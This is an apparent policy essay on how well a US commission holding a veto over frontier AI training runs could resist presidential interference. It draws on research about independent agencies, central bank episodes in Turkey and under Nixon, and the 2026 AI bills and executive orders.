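Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let presidents make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. Another president might use it to order a company to train a model for the army, or to make a cloud provider run an ally's job before a rival's.

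The Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with such an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that had trained without a permit would cite this protection against the commission's fine. The commission could answer that the Act does not excuse unlicensed runs, because a newer and more specific statute bans them. The commission might well win, but the hearing would probably come after the run. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the compute statute that no emergency order replaces a permit.

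A president could bypass a commission indirectly through the electricity supply. The order on reactors for national security also told the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres at or linked to Energy Department sites as critical defence facilities. If the president declares a grid emergency, federal law lets the secretary issue orders to protect the power supply of such facilities. In a shortage, a president could try to keep one developer's data centre running while a competitor's lost power, and a commission that licensed only training would have no authority to intervene.

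### Staying below the threshold

The easiest way around a compute veto may be to train a smaller model. Most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan describes, including some that advanced the frontier, would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 operations. A president who wanted an ally to train a comparable model would not have needed an exemption or a friendly commissioner.

Progress in algorithms widens this gap. Suppose a given level of ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and better methods halve the requirement each year. In two years it takes 10^26, and soon after a developer can reach it without applying. A lower threshold would cover more training runs, but at 10^25, the cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier would exceed it about every two weeks, and a short-staffed commission would have to judge far more applications than the handful a year that Belfield had in mind.

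A developer can also keep each training run under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. It might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later train it further with another 6 × 10^25, which brings the total above the threshold. A well-drafted statute would count all the computation behind a model, including what was used to train any earlier model it started from and for the reinforcement learning that followed.

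Even then, the commission would have to keep the threshold up to date by issuing rules, and under the February 2025 order each rule would need White House approval. A president whose ally benefited from an outdated threshold could leave the review unfinished.

### The 2026 vetting system

The White House already supervises frontier models without a commission. President Trump signed the order establishing this supervision on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He had worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

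Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, officials use classified benchmarks to test how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

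The system is voluntary, applies to release rather than training, and measures hacking ability rather than computing operations. The NSA director alone sets its threshold, which is secret. The president can replace the director at will, as he did in April 2025 when he dismissed General Timothy Haugh.

By some accounts, the administration soon went further than the text. Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who got early access to their strongest models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did the same with its cybersecurity model. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was now deciding which companies and organisations could use the latest models, and that it had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. The report relies on two unnamed sources.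 A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. In June, the White House had also denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, in a post quoted by Daily, Halse and colleagues in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The two accounts can be reconciled, because an official can ask for a restriction without issuing a formal approval. A company that hopes for government contracts, or fears a ban like the temporary one on an Anthropic model, has good reason to agree. The company could challenge a commission's written refusal in court, but an informal request leaves it with nothing to challenge.

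Unlike a commission's rules, the detailed framework is not public. The administration finished it in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that large technology companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August and that the plan was to exempt lower-cost open models. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, and describes a coalition from the left and the right that wants them published. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting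 White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation.

Some of this has a sound security reason. A model that can break into hospitals and power stations should reach their defenders before it reaches attackers, and publishing the exact benchmarks might help developers train around them. But security does not require one person to choose the recipients in private. For up to 30 days the government may have a model that no outside partner has, and officials who answer to the president then help decide who gets it next. A president could therefore keep sole use of a powerful model for a few weeks, or make a rival wait longer than a friend, without refusing anyone a permit.

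## Does removal protection make agencies act more independently?

Removal protection probably makes agencies somewhat more independent, but no study isolates its effect well. Surveys of US officials suggest that the White House has less direct say over commissions than over cabinet departments, although commissioners mostly follow their party. Research on central banks finds clearer benefits, mainly in countries whose governments obey their own laws. Almost none of this work examines the situation that matters most for a compute veto, when a commissioner must refuse something the head of government badly wants.

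### Few agencies have every protection

US statutes don't clearly separate independent agencies from ordinary ones, so researchers must decide which are independent before comparing them. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked the statutes of 81 agencies for seven features, including removal protection, fixed terms, party limits and the right to conduct their own lawsuits. Only 23 agencies had a removal clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which lawyers usually call independent, had none. No single feature appeared in every agency commonly thought independent, so Datla and Revesz place agencies on a spectrum rather than in two groups.

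Datla and Revesz treat a removal clause as an added deterrent to firing an agency head. Any such firing loses a president some political support. A clause makes the firing more conspicuous and invites a lawsuit, so a president needs a stronger motive. They also found that presidents had been cautious enough not to remove SEC commissioners, whether or not a clause protected them.

Most of the US evidence is weaker because, until 2025, commissioners with and without a removal clause had much the same job security in practice. A study from that period might therefore find no difference between the two groups even if fear of dismissal strongly affects behaviour.

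Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, measured independence more finely, using 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies. Because independence can't be observed directly, she used a statistical model to estimate it from these features. Each agency receives two scores, one for limits on whom a president may appoint or remove and one for limits on political review of the agency's decisions, such as White House clearance of its rules and budget.

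An agency can score well on one scale and badly on the other. In an earlier version of the work, Selin (2013) reports that limits on review affect how much influence politicians seem to have and warns that the usual focus on fixed terms and for-cause removal can hide important differences.

### What officials say about White House influence

*The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis 2023) provides the largest direct comparison. It uses surveys of federal executives from 2014, under President Obama, and 2020, under President Trump, with answers from 554 political appointees and 4,776 career officials. In one question, respondents rated how much influence various groups had over policy in their own agency, from 0 for none to 4 for a great deal.

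| Average influence over policy | Executive agencies, 2014 | Independent agencies, 2014 | Executive agencies, 2020 | Independent agencies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2.93 | 1.82 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 2.89 | 2.22 | 2.83 | 2.15 |
| Congressional committees | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.66 |

White House influence was about one point lower at independent agencies, and congressional influence was not enough higher to offset this. On its face, this finding favors supporters of commissions.

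Devins and Lewis nevertheless conclude that the design does not shield agencies from presidents. They point out that political appointees had as much influence at independent agencies as elsewhere, with an average of about 3.1, and even more at the large commissions. In their view, the White House does not need to contact a commission it has already filled with sympathetic people.

The survey cannot confirm that interpretation. A high score for appointees shows that commissioners run their agencies, as Congress intended, but not whether they would obey the president who chose them. An official who thinks the White House has little influence may be right, or may be overlooking its indirect influence.

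Respondents to the 2020 survey also rated how much each agency's agenda had changed after the change of president, on a scale from 0 to 3. Large commissions averaged 1.67 and executive agencies 1.95, a difference that could be due to chance. The agendas of smaller independent agencies changed much less, probably because new presidents give those agencies little attention. Reported change was slightly higher at commissions where President Trump had appointed a majority (1.97) than at those where he had not (1.84), but that difference could also be due to chance.

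These comparisons test all the features of commissions together, and many of the agencies in the sample never had removal protection. Of the 12 large commissions that Devins and Lewis single out, five have no removal clause according to the list by Datla and Revesz. Two of those five, the FCC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, were the only large commissions with above-average White House influence in 2014, and both reported some of the greatest agenda change in 2020. One would expect this pattern if removal clauses work. But both agencies also handle subjects on which the parties disagree sharply, such as internet regulation and discrimination, and that could explain the pattern equally well.

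The low response rate is a further reason for caution. It was about 24 per cent in 2014 and 11 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic. The researchers weighted the answers to match the whole group of executives, but weighting cannot correct for every difference between respondents and non-respondents.

Congress also does not choose at random which agencies to insulate. Devins and Lewis (2008) describe how Democrats in Congress made the Consumer Product Safety Commission independent because they distrusted President Nixon's ties to business. If legislators insulate agencies when they expect a fight with the president, commissions will tend to get the more contested subjects. A simple comparison with other agencies would then make the commission design look less effective than it is.

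### Expertise and influence inside government

A commission that cannot evaluate a safety case will find it hard to refuse one, so the quality of its staff matters too. The two best studies of this question disagree. Devins and Lewis asked officials to rate the workforces of other agencies they dealt with and collected 15,163 ratings. In 2014 independent agencies scored worse on average than executive ones, because the small ones scored very badly. Large commissions were rated about as skilled as executive agencies in both years surveyed.

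Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, used more than 190 million personnel records, rather than opinions, to score 261 agencies on their policy staff's education, length of service and pay, the number of such staff and their share of the workforce. Agencies with more structural independence scored higher. He explains this by arguing that people who care about policy will join an agency, and spend years learning its work, if they expect politicians to leave it alone.

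Personnel records avoid the rivalries and political opinions that can bias ratings, but they measure credentials rather than judgment. Neither study tests whether skilled staff would stand by an unwelcome finding. Their disagreement still weakens the claim that independence makes agencies less expert.

Independence can weaken an agency's influence over the rest of government. In the 2014 survey, Devins and Lewis found that independent agencies had much less influence than executive agencies over decisions involving several agencies. The Federal Reserve was the only independent agency with more influence than the average executive agency. A compute commission would have to argue with the Defense Department over which training runs were military, and its members' protection from removal would not help it win.

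Devins and Lewis advise Congress to stop using the independent design for new programmes but would keep it at the large existing commissions. They base this advice on the goals of the commissions' original designers, who wanted expert, stable and nonpartisan policy. Someone who wants a compute commission mainly as an obstacle to one person could accept most of their findings and still reject the advice, because independent agencies did better on White House influence, the measure closest to that purpose.

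### Partisan commissioners can still resist a president

The evidence that commissioners vote by party is stronger. Devins and Lewis report Daniel Ho's study of about 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006. A commissioner's party predicted the votes well, even after Ho controlled for the appointing president. A Democrat chosen by a Republican president still tended to vote as a Democrat.

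The Senate has reinforced this pattern by more often confirming nominees from both parties as a package. Ho found that the share of nominees confirmed within two days of another nominee to the same body rose from 24 per cent before 1980 to 48 per cent afterwards.

An agency's decisions can change quickly when its membership does. The National Labor Relations Board ruled against employers in about 80 per cent of cases under Nixon, Ford and Carter appointees, but in only about half under Reagan's, although its members had statutory removal protection throughout. The protection still worked, since it delays new appointments but does not control what the new members think.

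Devins and Lewis see another sign of growing presidential control in the briefs that four commissions filed at the Supreme Court. In the 1970s, the commissions sometimes openly contradicted the Solicitor General, who represents the government there. Between 1995 and 2004, they filed no competing brief in 157 cases. But the Solicitor General controls most of the government's litigation in that court, and the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations stopped two commissions from presenting their own views, so some of the apparent agreement may only reflect that control. Devins and Lewis call their wider conclusion, that presidents dominate a commission once their party has a majority on it, "more impressionistic" than the rest of the article.

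Loyalty to a party and loyalty to a president can lead to different votes on a compute veto. A commissioner with a secure seat might support a higher threshold because their party favors lighter regulation, but refuse to approve an unsafe run that belongs to the president's friend. The voting studies cannot show how often that happens, because they do not separate cases in which a president had a personal stake from thousands of ordinary ones.

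### Were the commissions political before *Slaughter*?

Zachary Price thinks *Slaughter* may change less than people expect because most commissions had long been politicised. In his 2026 post for Notice & Comment, he points to their policy swings and to Biden's FTC appointees, who pursued an ambitious progressive programme with White House support while still fully protected from removal. Attorneys general, by contrast, have always been removable at will, yet until the current administration they tried to keep prosecutions independent.

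He makes an exception for the Federal Reserve, which he thinks has earned its independence through a reputation for sound technical judgment. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, blocked all Federal Reserve confirmations until the government dropped its criminal investigation of the Fed's building costs. No comparable group of senators protected the FTC's members.

Price supports his view with the 2023 study by Devins and Lewis, which he says found little correlation between legal tenure protection and reputations for practical independence. His description overstates what the study can show, because many of the agencies it classes as independent have no removal clause, and White House influence was lower in that group.

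The strongest evidence against Price would be that protected commissioners refused presidents of their own party and that similar commissioners gave way once they could be fired. The years since 2025 make this comparison possible for the first time. Nuclear regulators have said publicly that they could lose their jobs over a licensing decision, which suggests that they see a difference. If researchers found that commissioners had always given their own party's president whatever he asked for, Price would be right that they had little independence left to lose.

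Devins (2026) goes further in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, blaming Congress for failing to defend the agencies it created and contending that everyday politics matters more than either statutory design or the Supreme Court's removal doctrine. Tillis's success fits that view, but Lisa Cook's case fits it less well. The same president tried to dismiss members of the FTC and the Federal Reserve within six months, under the same Senate, and Cook kept her seat because judges ordered it. Political support may have influenced the judges, as Price suspects, but their ruling still decided who could vote.

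### The FTC before and after the firings

The FTC offers a before-and-after case involving AI. In September 2024, when Democrats held three of the five seats, the commission voted three to two to bring a case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Both Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, published dissents. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service.

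President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC in January 2025 and fired the two remaining Democrats in March. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025, an all-Republican commission cancelled the Rytr order, citing the plan.

The same month, an executive order directed the FTC's chair to issue a policy statement on AI within 90 days, explaining when federal law overrides certain state AI laws. The statement appeared in the days after *Slaughter*, well past the deadline. According to Branch, the commission asserted that Section 5 of the FTC Act, its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, could override some state AI laws, but admitted that the Act does not expressly say so. The White House policies it tracks include the Action Plan and a presidential order against "woke AI" in government.

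The commission did what the president had asked, on a legal theory that many states would dispute, but this does not show that the firings were the cause. Ferguson had opposed the Rytr case before Trump returned to office, and Republicans were due to gain a majority without any firings. A fully protected Republican majority might have cancelled the same order and issued the same statement.

The firings more clearly explain why the FTC had no Democrats to publish dissents, as its two Republicans had done in 2024. But one agency's record across one change of president is not enough to separate the effect of the firings from that of the election. A better test would compare the FTC with a similar commission that went through the same election and kept its minority members.

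### Central banks and the inflation record

Researchers have studied central banks much more, partly because economists can compare their performance across countries. Before elections, governments want low interest rates, which raise employment quickly and prices later. In theory, central bankers who are protected from removal should therefore deliver lower inflation.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each central bank's independence mainly on its legal position, including how governments appointed its leaders and whether it had to finance deficits. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, near the other end of the scale, averaged about 8 per cent. Countries with more independent banks did not have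 slower growth or higher unemployment.

A correlation across 16 countries cannot show what causes what. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation produces both low inflation and an independent central bank. Voters who remember a currency collapse, as Germans did, might have the same effect. If either explanation is right, copying the German statute would achieve little in a country without similar opposition to inflation.

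Evidence from poorer countries supports part of that objection. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries and counted how often governors left office. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Argentina had a new governor roughly once a year, regardless of the term set by statute.

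Turnover is therefore a useful measure of actual rather than legal independence. But a compliant governor may stay for decades, which would make a captured bank look independent. Inflation can also cause turnover. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) studied 137 countries and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job.

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, extended this research from central banks to other regulators. They compared the independence written into agencies' statutes with signs that politicians had interfered with the tenure of agency heads, and found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence. Their result is the best reason to reject the view that legal protection has no practical effect. But their measure of actual independence, like turnover in general, reflects whether officials keep their jobs,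 which is easier to count than whether they decide honestly.

Pressure can also work on officials who keep their jobs. Before the 1972 election, President Nixon pressed Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns for easier money, and White House tapes recorded some of their conversations. Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016 for *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). Nixon had 160 such contacts, while Clinton had six in eight years.

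Most meetings don't involve pressure, so Drechsel used the surge in contacts in late 1971, when the tapes confirm Nixon's purpose, to identify what pressure looks like in the data. Using a model, he estimates that six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's eventually raises the price level by about 8 per cent and has no clear effect on growth. The exact size is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on one episode, which coincided with price controls and was soon followed by an oil crisis.

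Burns had the same for-cause protection that Cook relied on half a century later, but he was Nixon's former adviser and owed him the job. Removal protection lets officials refuse a president's request but does not make them want to. If a president appointed a friend as commissioner, that friend could approve an ally's training run without anyone mentioning dismissal.

### Turkey's central bank governors

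Turkey shows what can happen when a head of government dismisses officials until one agrees. A 2001 reform made Turkey's central bank legally independent. In 2018, as the country moved to an executive presidency, President Erdoğan gained the power to appoint the bank's governor alone. He believed that high interest rates cause inflation, a view that nearly all economists reject.

President Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, the governor of Turkey's central bank, in July 2019, before the end of his term, and complained openly that he had not cut rates when told to. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24 to 19.75 per cent within three weeks and to 8.25 per cent by the following May. Erdoğan replaced Uysal in November 2020, after the lira had fallen steeply.

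The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the interest rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent in four months. Erdoğan fired him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira lost as much as 15 per cent when markets opened. His replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a critic of high rates, waited until September and then cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of the year. In October Erdoğan dismissed three members of the committee that set the rate.

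Turkey's official inflation was below 16 per cent when Ağbal left and passed 85 per cent in October 2022. Higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain some of the rise. Inflation in the euro area, which faced the same shock, peaked at under 11 per cent.

The Turkish case is better evidence of a link between dismissal and policy than most statistical studies provide, because the president explained his reasons and policy changed when he replaced the governor. It is less useful as a test of removal protection, since the legal protection had largely gone before Ağbal's dismissal. The case shows that a determined leader can use at-will removal to change policy. Whether a stronger statute would have stopped him depends on whether Turkish judges would have enforced it.

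Uysal delivered the cuts and still lost his job when the results were bad, so obeying the president does not guarantee an official's job. A president who wanted a compliant official may later want someone to blame.

### Hungary's data protection supervisor

A government can also end a protected term by abolishing the office. András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008. He checked how public bodies and companies used personal information, and European Union law required him to act with "complete independence". Hungary's new constitution replaced his office with another authority from 1 January 2012, and the government ended his term almost three years early. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi, whom the prime minister had proposed, to head the new authority for nine years.

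Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions and that Jóri's post had ceased to exist. The European Commission took the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) on 8 April 2014. The judges accepted that a country may change its model of supervision, but held that it must let the serving official finish the term unless a ground for removal in the existing law applies.

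The court reasoned that if a government could end a supervisor's term whenever it liked, the threat alone might lead the supervisor into "a form of prior compliance with the political authority". It did not look for a decision that Jóri had softened out of fear, because EU law forbade the risk itself. The judgment is therefore good evidence of why lawyers value fixed terms, but it does not show how much behaviour changes without them.

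The ruling came 27 months after Jóri left and less than six months before his term would have ended. As in the early US cases, the official won, but the government's new appointee, Péterfalvi, kept the post. Jóri's case went to a court outside Hungary, which the prime minister's majority in parliament could not overrule. A national compute commission would usually have no such court above it, and a legislature loyal to the head of government could replace the commission with a new one, as Hungary did.

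### How far the evidence applies to a compute veto

The central bank findings are most relevant to a leader's motive for interfering. The Nixon and Erdoğan episodes suggest that some leaders will persistently pressure one small body for a short-term gain. These episodes are a closer match for a compute veto than the average behaviour of the FCC, where most votes never come to a president's attention.

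The checks that correct central banks would work much less well for a compute commission. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and currency traders reacted to Ağbal's dismissal within hours of the market's opening. No published number would show that a commission had approved an unsafe training run or blocked a safe one. The safety case might be secret, and a refused run leaves no model to examine, so a captured commission could look merely cautious or generous for years.

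Observers could still see early departures from a compute commission, and a string of them would be a warning, as it was in Turkey. But Burns served out his time as chair, so a lack of early departures would be little evidence of independence.

The statistical methods behind most of these studies also fail when decisions are rare. Ho had about 100,000 votes to analyse. If a compute commission decided four applications a year and approved one in twenty as a political favour, it would grant one favour every five years. No researcher could detect that favour in the voting record, but a president might need only one exclusive run.

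Because applications would be rare, each would attract intense attention from competitors, journalists and Congress, which might help honest commissioners. Few people follow a routine broadcasting case. However, the Federal Reserve's defenders include banks and investors who lose money when politicians set interest rates. The companies best placed to defend a compute commission would be its own applicants, and a developer that expected a favourable decision from the president would have little reason to help.

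Mistakes in using a compute veto are also harder to undo than mistakes in setting interest rates, because new commissioners could not take back a model that the president's ally had finished training. Turkey's central bank could still change course after a delay that had badly hurt Turks. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed a governor who raised the main rate from 8.5 to 45 per cent in about eight months.

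## What protection can US law still give a compute veto?

Congress probably cannot stop a president from firing the members of a commission that licenses training runs, but it can limit what the president gains by firing them. A statute can set the number of votes a permit needs, require the Senate to confirm new members, and make officials give reasons that a judge can review. The AI proposals that circulated in Washington in 2026 use few of these tools. Those that say who holds a blocking power usually give it to an official the president can dismiss at any time.

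### Who would hold the power under the 2026 proposals

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, comes closest to a compute veto. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping the developer's control. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold, so a developer could not stay under it by training in stages.

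The bill amounts to an objection rule under which only the secretary can object. A president could protect an ally's training run by telling the secretary not to object, and could fire a secretary who refused. The secretary might also struggle to stop a run partway through. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway through its first run does not yet qualify.

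Most of the detailed work would fall to a new under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts, but the new bill authorises neither. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before blocking a model but would not need their agreement. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan describes were already below it.

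Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated a different bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Neither report mentions any government power over training. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in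 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee could take up the bill only in the session after the November election.

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create an AI Risk Board inside the Commerce Department. The heads of several agencies would choose its members for terms of up to three years, and the members would elect their own chair and vote on replacements. The board would design tests but could not block a model. The bill's safeguard for classified information could easily become a way to dismiss members, because a member must leave the board if the commerce secretary decides that they should not see such information.

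Senate Democrats' later bill to create an AI Safety Board did not advance past September. If Congress gave such a board the power to block models, *Slaughter* would almost certainly let the president fire its members. Other senators proposed an AI "kill switch", a separate safety bill and a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these three proposals.

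Gadinis describes the Treasury's idea as a "FINRA for AI" that reports to a Treasury official. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version might employ its own experts and collect its own fees, but the president could still dismiss the Treasury official who oversees it.

Anthropic's draft bill would give more of the decision to a judge. The government could block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a court for the order (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced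 release blocks*, 2026). Neely also warns that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

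The next month, the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. His outline would give the government power to block risky training. If Congress gave that power to an ordinary department, the president would control it through the department's head.

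Of these proposers, only Sunstein wants a commission. He suggests that it might have to consult the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the White House budget director in some cases. A drafter should make clear that the commission does not have to obey them.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027 unless both houses pass them in the last weeks of the year.

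### Four votes out of five

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission, adopts a consent rule and requires four votes to approve a run. If the president fires three members who oppose the administration, the two remaining members, both allies of the president, cannot license anyone. If a majority of the sitting members could act, as at the FTC, those two could immediately license a friendly company.

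| Stage | Can the president's ally get a permit? | Can a rival get a permit? |
|---|---|---|
| All five members in office | Only if two opponents agree | Only if one of the president's allies agrees |
| Three opponents fired | No | No |
| Senate confirms one new ally | No | No |
| Senate confirms a second new ally | Yes | Only if the president's allies agree |

A supermajority rule therefore protects well against favouritism until the Senate acts. It also stops a president from getting one permit approved and then emptying the commission, because that permit would need votes from two opponents.

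But the four-vote rule makes it easier to block a rival. With all five members in office, the president's three opponents could approve a rival's run under a majority rule. If a permit needs four votes, the president's two allies can block it without anyone being fired. Firing the opponents would then add little beyond removing the members who might object.

An objection rule that required four votes to block a run would reverse these effects. Two allies could not block a rival, but after the firings nobody could block the president's friends either. Congress could combine the two rules by requiring four votes to approve a government run and four votes to stop a private one. In this example, the army would then need support from at least two opponents.

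Courts enforce rules on how many members a commission needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board fell to two members at the end of 2007, and those two decided almost 600 cases in 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members could not exercise the board's powers. If two allies on an AI commission issued a permit without the required number of members, a judge should find it invalid, but perhaps only after the developer had finished training. The statute would therefore have to let someone ask for an immediate court order.

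The statute would also need to specify who may act against a training run that has no permit. If the commission needs four votes to send inspectors or go to court, firing three members disables its enforcement as well as its licensing. The president's ally could then train unlawfully with little risk of action by the commission. Requiring fewer votes would help if an opponent were left to order an inspection alone, but in this example none is.

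Congress could give part of the job to state officials, whom the president cannot fire. The FRONTIER Act provides for the department to send certain reports and referrals to state attorneys general who ask for them. If a compute statute also let attorneys general sue over unlicensed runs, they could still go to court even if the commission had no members. However, they would have trouble learning about a classified run, and a federal court might not let a state interfere with the army's own computers.

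The legal risk of quorum and supermajority rules seems fairly low. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set generally applicable procedures for agencies. The president can still dismiss every member, so these rules do not recreate the protection that *Slaughter* struck down. A president could argue that a rule for one commission, meant to give the opposition a veto, is not a general procedure. But Congress did not have to create the licensing power, and it may decide how many people must agree to use it.

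The practical drawback is more certain. A commission that needs four votes may fail to approve good applications, especially if the parties disagree about AI. Under a consent rule, a deadlock stops every large run in the country. Developers would then press Congress to weaken the rule or the White House to get around it.

### What party limits and the Senate add

A partisan-balance rule makes the four-vote requirement harder to meet. If both of the president's remaining allies belong to the president's party and the law allows that party three seats, the president can add only one more party member. The fourth vote must come from outside the party.

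At the FTC, a president loses nothing by leaving the opposition's seats empty. On a commission that needs four votes, three members of one party cannot approve anything, so a president who wants a permit approved has to nominate a fourth member from outside the party. A president who only wants to block rivals can still leave the seats empty.

Presidents could also look for a loyal independent, or a member of the other party who agrees with them about AI. Congress could make this harder by requiring the president to choose from a list drawn up by the opposition's leaders in the Senate. That would create a serious constitutional problem, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate principal officers. Even Taft accepted in *Myers* that Congress may set qualifications for an office, as long as they are not so narrow that Congress in effect makes the choice.

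An ordinary party limit leaves the president many more candidates, but it too is open to legal challenge after *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that presidents need officers they can trust, and a president might object to appointing anyone from the opposing party. If a court struck down the limit but kept the four-vote rule, the president could fill all three empty seats with members of their own party. That rule would then delay approvals only until the Senate confirmed two of them.

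The outcome in the example therefore depends on the Senate. If the president's opponents control it, they can refuse to confirm the commissioners who would cast the third and fourth votes, and no favoured run gets a permit. If the president's supporters control it, the wait may last only weeks, as it did for Reagan's first nominees. Senators also lose their leverage over a commissioner once they confirm that person, because they cannot withdraw the confirmation after a suspicious vote.

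The Senate cannot force a president to nominate anyone, so it cannot stop a president from leaving the commission empty to block a rival. It also has no vote on an unlicensed run, though it can help a little by screening the officials who would notice one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may require Senate confirmation for inferior officers as well as principal ones. An AI statute could require it for the commission's general counsel and chief of inspections. The president might still be able to fire them, but could not permanently replace them with a department lawyer without Senate confirmation, as happened with the general counsel's post at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

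The Constitution lets presidents fill seats without a Senate vote when the Senate is in recess. These temporary appointments last until the end of the Senate's next session. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a recess of less than ten days is normally too short, and that the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided it can do business. A Senate that opposes the president can therefore prevent recess appointments by meeting briefly every few days, but a supportive Senate could adjourn for two weeks so that the president can appoint members to supply the missing votes. Congress could specify that only confirmed members count towards the required four, but a president would argue that a statute cannot make a constitutional appointment worthless.

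### Written reasons and a judge

Congress can also require officials to explain a decision and let a court cancel it if the explanation is inadequate. Judges review agency decisions this way every week, so the legal risk is small. But the protection varies greatly depending on whether a president wants to stop a rival or help a friend.

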